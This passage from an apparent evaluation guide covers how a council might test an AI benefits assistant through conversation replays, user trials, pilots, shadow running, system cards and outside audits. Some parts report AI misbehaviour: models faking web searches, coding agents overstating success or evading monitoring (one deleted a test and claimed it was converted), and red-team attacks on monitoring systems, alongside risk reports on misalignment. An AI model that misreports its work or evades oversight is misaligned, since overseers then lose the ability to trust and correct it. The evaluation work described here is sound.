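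The method's one discovery was also made in hindsight. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI later replayed conversations from before that release and found that its automated audit would have caught the problem in time. That is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. For GPT-5.4, the replays then underestimated its frequency by a factor of 21.

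To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Both the users and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay software. That difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between its software for generating replies and the version that serves the public, and says it has since fixed the mismatch.

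### Agents that use tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot. Its next step depends on what it finds in files or databases, which may have changed since the original conversation. Testers also cannot safely connect an untested agent to live systems.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model was then shown a real and a simulated version of the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

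The team tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's staff. When it replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. GPT-5.5 was forecast to do worse than GPT-5.4 on most kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI now uses such results as evidence for releases. It reported that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, an earlier model.

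The simulator is most reliable when the new model does roughly what the old one did, because the simulator can then reuse the recorded responses. When the new model acts very differently, the simulator has to invent more of the responses, and these unusual cases are often the ones testers most want to learn about.

### Evaluators without private logs

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own product, and it usually can't share them. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them.

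WildChat is a public alternative. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using the WildChat replays, they could also identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

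Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For the kinds of misbehaviour where graders normally use that reasoning, the average error was a factor of 3.1 with the reasoning hidden and 2.5 with it visible, but the difference could have been chance.

An error of 2.44 is small enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but too large to choose between two models with similar records. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because the people in it were talking to ChatGPT.

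Outsiders can also study real use after release. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from the staff of Transluce, the research group that published the work. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Testers could replay the openings of such sessions with the next coding agent.

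### What replays miss

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Testers could include more of the risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations include situations that would set off the failure. Testers still need red teaming to look for failures that the old conversations would not set off.

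Past conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can handle tasks that the old one couldn't, people will start to ask for them. Even without a new model, behaviour in real use often varied more from week to week than between releases, partly because the system prompt changed. Recent conversations are probably the best guide.

The replay stops after one reply, so it does not show how people would react. A warmer model might encourage users to confide in it more, and a more confident one might stop them from checking its answers. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but a simulated user can only approximate how real people would respond.

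Privacy rules narrow the ChatGPT sample, which left out people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use through the programming interface. A public body that buys access to a model normally uses that interface, so even very good forecasts for ChatGPT would be of little help in predicting how a benefits assistant would behave.

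All of this evidence comes from one company, which tested its own models with its own graders, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations. The graders also rely on models writing down their reasoning honestly, which may not last. A low rate of misbehaviour across ordinary conversations is weak evidence about rare situations in which a model has something to gain by misbehaving. OpenAI itself cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

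### Replaying the council's own enquiries

The council has no past conversations with its assistant, but it has last year's emails and web chats between residents and staff. If there are 100,000 of these, it could pick 3,000 at random, remove personal details, cut each one off after a resident's message and let the assistant write the next reply.

If graders find 60 replies wrong, the failure rate is 2%, and the true rate for such enquiries is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. At 50,000 conversations a month, that means roughly 750 to 1,250 wrong answers, provided residents ask the assistant the same things they asked staff.

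Benefit rates will have changed since many of the enquiries arrived. The council could load the guidance as it stood on the date of each enquiry and compare the assistant's reply with what staff wrote at the time. This takes little extra work, but staff make mistakes, so a second officer should check a sample of their answers. Alternatively, the council could use today's guidance and have officers write new answers. That takes more work but tests the assistant with the guidance it will use to answer residents.

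A random sample will contain very few of the most serious enquiries. If 200 of the 100,000 mention suicide or imminent homelessness, a sample of 3,000 will include about six. The council could instead replay all 200, along with 2,800 of the others. Suppose the assistant fails on 10 of the 200 and 56 of the 2,800. Simply adding these up gives 66 failures in 3,000, or 2.2%, which is too high because the sample contains too many crises. The council should weight each group by its real share:

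(0.002 × 5%) + (0.998 × 2%) = 2.0%

The overall rate hardly changes, but the council now knows that the assistant fails in 5% of crises, which would affect about five people a month.

The council should put upheld complaints in a separate test set, which every new version of the assistant should pass. OpenAI built tests from incidents with one of its agents and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The council should leave these cases out when it estimates the overall failure rate, because it chose them for having gone wrong.

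Replay becomes more useful after launch, when the developer brings out a new model. The council can then use residents' real conversations with the assistant, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It should first replay some of them with the old model. If the old model does much better or worse than it did in real use, the replay is flawed, and the council should fix it before testing the new model. It should also compare its forecast of the new model's failure rate with the guess that the new model will fail as often as the old one.

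Benefit enquiries mention illness, debt and violence at home, and deleting names may not be enough to protect people. Neighbours could easily identify a father of triplets whose shop burned down in March. The council's data protection officer should approve the work before it starts, and the contract should stop the model's provider from keeping the enquiries or training on them.

The old enquiries can't show how residents would use the assistant. They may write less to a chatbot than to a person, or tell it things they would be ashamed to tell an officer. People who never contacted the council because its office closed at five are missing from the records, and they may use the assistant most. A replay also ends before the resident reads the reply, so the council would need a pilot with live users to find out whether residents understood the reply and applied for the benefit.

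## Trials with users and limited pilots

A system that answers correctly in tests can still fail when people use it. A resident may not tell the council's assistant that her son has started work, because she doesn't know it affects her claim. She may read "you may qualify" as "you qualify", or trust a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Another resident may get a correct answer and ignore it. Replayed conversations end before the resident reacts, so testers need to watch people use the system. They can do this in a trial, where researchers choose the participants and the tasks, or in a pilot, where people use the system for real.

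### The Oxford study of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

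The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which language models played the patients.

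| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that nearly half of its responses named one.

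Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Users also failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users did little better than if they had picked from those suggestions at random.

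The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The simulated patients were a poor guide to what real people would do. They did better on average, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would handle well, and did not predict at all in which scenarios people would name the right conditions. Exam questions were no more useful. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The council could use simulated residents to find obvious faults cheaply,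 but it would still need to test the system with real residents.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. OpenAI said it has phased out the model in the study and that its current models are significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But the old models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped users much. A newer model could help more by asking better questions and giving clearer advice. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users.

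### A newer trial with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google system that runs on Gemini 2.5 models. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment. AMIE asks the patient questions, summarises what it has understood and invites corrections before it suggests possible diagnoses. This avoids one of the main problems in Oxford, where users had to know which facts mattered.

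Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to see a clinician. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of these cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what patients understood or would have done without a clinician. The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether using AMIE left patients better off.

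The patients were not typical of the clinic either. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. The researchers excluded people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone who could not use a device other than a phone. A council that recruited the same way would miss many of the residents most likely to struggle with its assistant.

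The council could run a smaller version of the Oxford study. It would give volunteers invented circumstances, randomly assign half of them to the assistant and half to the existing web pages, and check whether each person picked the right benefit and knew what to do next. If 60% succeed with the web pages and 70% with the assistant, the council needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Before paying for this trial, it should watch a dozen people use the assistant and fix whatever confuses them. Bean's team ran three small pilots first and rewrote its instructions as a result.

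### A trial of the whole workflow

Professionals can also fail to benefit from a good system's answers. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI did better on its own. The benefit depends on how professionals use the AI in their work, so researchers in Sweden tested a complete breast cancer screening process that included AI.

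Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it (Lund University).

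| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row shows that radiologists with AI detected a larger share of the cancers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It does not show how much the women benefited, because some cancers found at screening grow too slowly to cause harm. The second row rules out the possibility that the AI group found more cancers just by raising more false alarms.

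The third row shows "interval cancers", those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. These are closer to the harm that screening is meant to prevent. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates work out to about 82 women with AI and 93 without. A gap of 11 women could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

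The trial mainly tested whether AI made screening worse. The researchers had decided in advance that they needed to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, and they narrowly did. A hospital can therefore be fairly confident that this arrangement is not much worse than two radiologists, but it can't yet claim that AI prevents interval cancers. None of the three measures shows whether fewer women died.

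The results apply only to the arrangement the researchers tested, so a hospital that used the same software to replace its radiologists would need new evidence. Such trials are also slow. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A council's supplier would probably replace its language model several times during a trial this long.

### Running the system in the shadows

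In shadow running, also called a silent trial, the system receives real cases as they arrive and records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Council staff would keep answering residents' web chats while the assistant drafted its own replies out of sight, and an officer would compare the two afterwards. This tests the assistant with current guidance, the current volume of enquiries and the questions residents are asking that week. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends shadow running because past data may not reflect the mix of cases and working conditions in real use. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive.

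*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that tested software for finding abnormalities on chest X-rays. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the software's output, so it could not affect anyone's care. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

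There is no standard way to run such a trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found that methods vary and cites another review that found no formal guidance. A supplier that says its product has "run in shadow mode" should therefore state how long the trial lasted, how many cases it covered, and who checked the answers.

Shadow running can't show how people respond to the system. It also suits single decisions better than conversations. The resident sees only the officer's replies, so after the first message the conversation follows the officer's questions rather than the assistant's.

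### A pilot in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit. The tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert, but they can overrule it.

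*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool in stages. An early version in 2024 gave advice only when an officer asked for it. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then built a version that checked every visit automatically, and its staff tested it before using it with patients. They found, for example, that closing one red alert could set off another before the officer had finished typing.

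In January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so they did not see its alerts. Penda compared how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month there was little difference. The alerts were generally good, but officers often ignored them.

Penda also sent observers to watch officers at work, and they found that the tool had become slow because so many officers were using it at once, a problem earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda coached officers, appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to help the others, and showed officers how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell substantially.

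The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of them without knowing which officers had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice directly caused harm. When Penda phoned patients later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

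A more rigorous trial of an almost identical tool followed at Penda's clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how often treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the tool, but the result was still compatible with no effect. Officers with the tool did record better diagnoses and treatment plans.

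Officers still did not follow much of the advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced the tool's effect.

An average can also hide important cases. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A few such cases would barely change a failure rate based on over 9,000 patients. But the average is still the better guide to whether the tool helps patients overall, and here it showed no clear improvement. The council should likewise count how many residents receive the right benefit, as well as how many replies are correct.

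### Staged release and a way back

The council could release its assistant in four stages. Staff would first use it to draft replies, checking each one before sending it. Then 200 invited residents would use it while an officer watched. After that, the council would offer it to 5% of visitors to its website during office hours, and finally to everyone. After each stage, staff should pause to read the conversations and decide whether to continue.

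Brodeur and colleagues built in such a pause. They recruited ten patients and then stopped until staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. Throughout the study, a doctor watched every chat by video call and had to stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- anything else in the conversation that might lead to clinical harm
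- a request from the patient to stop.

The doctors never had to stop a chat. They added remarks in three cases, including one where they corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats. By the calculation used earlier for test suites, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. This result is also for AMIE with a doctor watching, so removing the doctor would be a new stage with its own risks.

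Some stopping rules should stop the pilot after a single event, such as a dangerous reply to someone in crisis. Others can use a count. Suppose the council will accept wrong answers in 3% of conversations, and officers check the first 200. If the true rate is 3%, they should expect about six wrong answers and will find 12 or more only about one time in 50, so the council could stop the pilot at the twelfth. If the true rate is 8%, this rule will stop it nearly nine times in ten. The council should write down its rules before the pilot starts and name the person who can stop it.

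The council can only stop the pilot if the old service still works, so it should keep its phone staff and web pages in place and practise switching the assistant off. Switching it off won't help residents who have already missed a deadline because of its answers. The council should therefore record which version of the assistant answered each resident and, where residents agree, keep their contact details, so that an officer can find and phone those affected.

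Staff should also check that the limits on a pilot work. In the trial run by Agweyu and colleagues, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some officers in the control group. Changes during a pilot also weaken the evidence. In Brodeur's study, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow, so each model produced only about half of the results. If the council changes its model halfway through, it should start counting again.

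### What a small pilot misses

Suppose the assistant has a fault that produces a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, and the council runs a pilot of 2,000. The chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 = 18%

The pilot will therefore probably finish without a sign of a fault that would cause about five dangerous replies a month after launch.

| Conversations in the pilot | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
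|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If officers read only one in ten of the 2,000 conversations, the chance of finding the rarer fault falls from 18% to 2%, and complaints are unlikely to bring it back up to 18%. A short pilot can also miss whole kinds of enquiry. A pilot in June, for instance, will include few questions about the new benefit rates that start in April.

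Showing that a system changes how often a rare harm occurs takes even more cases, because people also suffer that harm without the system. In the Nairobi trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

A pilot of 2,000 conversations is still worth running because it will almost certainly reveal common problems, such as slow replies or a question that half of residents misunderstand. To guard against rare failures, the council should rely more on red teaming and its separate set of crisis messages, send residents in crisis to a person, and keep checking conversations after launch.

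### Testing on people who need the service

Bean and colleagues used invented symptoms so that bad advice could not hurt anyone. This made the test less realistic, because participants did not feel the fear and urgency of a real emergency. The researchers recommend moving towards more realistic conditions only after a system succeeds with invented cases. The council can follow the same order by testing with volunteers and made-up circumstances before using real claims.

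People in a trial should normally know about the test and be able to refuse. Patients in Boston gave written consent after being told that refusing would not affect their care. A doctor corrected AMIE's errors before the patients left the call. Agweyu's team also obtained written consent. The earlier Penda study relied on the clinics' general consent form, and an ethics committee agreed that this was enough because the research did not change the care patients would otherwise have received. Relying on a general form is easier to defend when a trained officer makes every decision than when a chatbot replies directly to the public.

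Benefit claimants can't take their claim to another council, and some will worry that refusing to use the assistant could count against them. The assistant's first message should therefore say that it is an AI system on trial and offer them the choice of talking to a person instead, without a longer wait. The council should also decide in advance how it will compensate residents who lose money because of a wrong answer during the pilot.

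Leaving vulnerable people out of a pilot protects them at first, but the council then launches the system with no evidence of how well it works for them. It is better to include some of them with more support. For example, a welfare rights adviser could sit beside a resident who reads little English and correct any mistakes the system makes before she acts on them.

Shadow running raises the opposite problem, because the system may detect something that staff miss. *Transforming sepsis management*, on AI that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, notes that silent trials may withhold warnings that could have helped patients. If the council's assistant flags a message as suicidal during a shadow run, an officer should see the flag straight away. This makes the comparison between the assistant and the staff slightly less reliable, but the council could not justify leaving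 the warning unread.

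## Developers' published results and outside assessment

The council would not learn, even from a long pilot, whether the model behind its assistant could help someone make a weapon, or whether it would hide evidence from the people checking it. For questions like these, the council has to rely on the developer's own results and on outsiders who have examined the model or the company.

Developers publish two main kinds of document. A system card comes with a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran on it. In a risk report, the developer covers several models and argues how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Both can save a buyer a lot of work, but neither describes the complete system the buyer will run.

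### Reading a system card

System cards vary, but the fuller ones usually cover most of these subjects:

| Subject | What the council can learn | What it still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Whether the bare model is too strict or too lax | The same balance with its own instructions and filters |
| Resisting known attacks | Whether old tricks still work | Attacks on the complete assistant |
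| Factual accuracy | Little, because the assistant should answer from official guidance | Answers based on its own pages |
| Bias on standard questions | A warning, if the results are poor | Answers to residents who describe the same facts in different words |
| Help with weapons or hacking | Most of what it needs | Nothing, unless it trains the model further |
| Deceiving users or evading control | Little for a chatbot, more for a system that can take actions | Behaviour with the tools the system will have |

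Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from a university centre that studies large AI models, quotes the system card for Claude 4. According to the card, the public web data used in training ran up to March 2025. The model could not have learned the April 2026 benefit rates from that data, so a council using it would need to supply every current figure through its guidance pages.

The developer's figures describe the model before the council changes anything. Suppose a card reports that the model needlessly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, and the council adds an input filter that wrongly blocks another 2%. The assistant will turn away about 2.5% of harmless requests, or roughly 1,250 conversations a month, and four-fifths of those refusals will come from the filter, which the developer never tested. The card's figures also don't cover how the model performs with the council's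 documents and residents. The Oxford study of medical advice showed that much can go wrong when people use even a knowledgeable model.

A council that runs an open model on its own computers takes on more of the work of making it safe. OpenAI warns in the model card for its open gpt-oss models that some organisations will need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted services. Once such a model is public, attackers can retrain it to stop it refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI can't withdraw it or add protections.

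Results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment, and that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The council should therefore record which version each result covers, and treat the result as expired when the developer replaces that version.

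### Reading a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, and a buyer should first check which models it covers. Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July 2026, concentrating on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic released Opus 5 after that date, so a council that bought Opus 5 would need a later assessment.

The buyer should then check which harms the document covers. It covers catastrophic harms, including those from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The council's main risk is wrong advice about housing benefit, which is not a catastrophic harm, so the council will learn little about that risk from the document.

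The argument about misalignment consists of eight main claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in all settings. But if a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on the models being well-behaved or not very capable than on Anthropic's ability to stop a dangerous one.

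Most of the argument also concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic judges that a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use, which is reassuring but does not cover smaller harms. It lists several ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes. The document includes Claude's review of the assessment, which a buyer should not count as an outside opinion, since Anthropic built Claude.

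A risk rating can be wrong without anyone knowing. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated two of four risks as more severe than before, though neither rose above "low". It raised one of them after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it gave the earlier rating, so a buyer who read that rating could not have known about it.

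### How often developers publish results

Developers differ in how much they publish, and buyers can't count on finding the details they need. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found public reporting "sparse and inconsistent". System cards often left out how a test worked, and some did not name the outside evaluators who took part. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini, although the models' system card named the general types of data. That score does not measure how often OpenAI publishes safety results.

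For October 2025 to November 2026, METR's *Updates* page, another partial source, lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents and pre-release evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Buyers can therefore usually find some outside evidence on those two companies' leading models, but may not find it for every developer. Outside assessment is voluntary for developers, and Brundage's team found that most of it involved only a few companies.

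### What outsiders can see

Most outside evaluators use the same public interface as any customer. They can choose their own tests, compare rival products and usually publish without asking permission. But they can't examine unreleased models, usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

Some evaluators get deeper access to the model, such as an early version or its full written reasoning, though the developer decides who gets this access and when. Anthropic has given Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to its systems at several stages of development. Both institutes have expertise in national security that few companies can match. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes' pre-release tests have found safety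 problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add to the evidence for them.

Evaluators with staff-like access can study a company as well as its models, by interviewing employees, watching training and checking whether internal safeguards work. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In work that METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses that nobody could have looked for through a public interface alone.

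This kind of access also lets assessors compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. A council will rarely need such detail to approve a chatbot, but an organisation that plans to let agents change its code or move its money has more reason to read the report.

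### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has repeatedly accepted a conclusion while criticising the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that one missing answer was counted as a "no".

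METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A buyer who read only the conclusion would not have known that METR's agreement depended mostly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

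In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

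The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters to buyers because it may not apply to the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new safety argument. Good safeguards could protect against harm from both models, but the reviewers found the safeguards less convincing.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

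METR had much more access for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

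In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Outsiders who saw only the public version would have come away with too much confidence.

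According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still can't check most of its reasoning. They have to take METR's word for the evidence, which is better than having to take Anthropic's.

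### The terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but for another organisation. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have. Since then, they have agreed to terms that differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

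In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, and records of earlier runs |
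| Time | Over eleven weeks for the November assessment | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None for the November assessment, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Control of publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove non-public information | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information |
| Unreleased models | METR's November review covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Transluce can study at least one but cannot publish results about it |
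| Openness about limits | METR can say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic removed | Transluce can say what access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

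In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, both in training and in use inside OpenAI. Apollo also negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

A developer that controls which assessments are published can release one that came out well by chance. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and five firms each run 100 independent tests. Each firm has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five sees none (1 − 0.63^5). The developer could then release only that firm's report. A deployer should therefore ask whether other assessments exist, as well as reading the one the supplier provides.

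*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors disclose them. The delay protects users if the problem is a way around a safeguard, provided that the delay has a fixed end.

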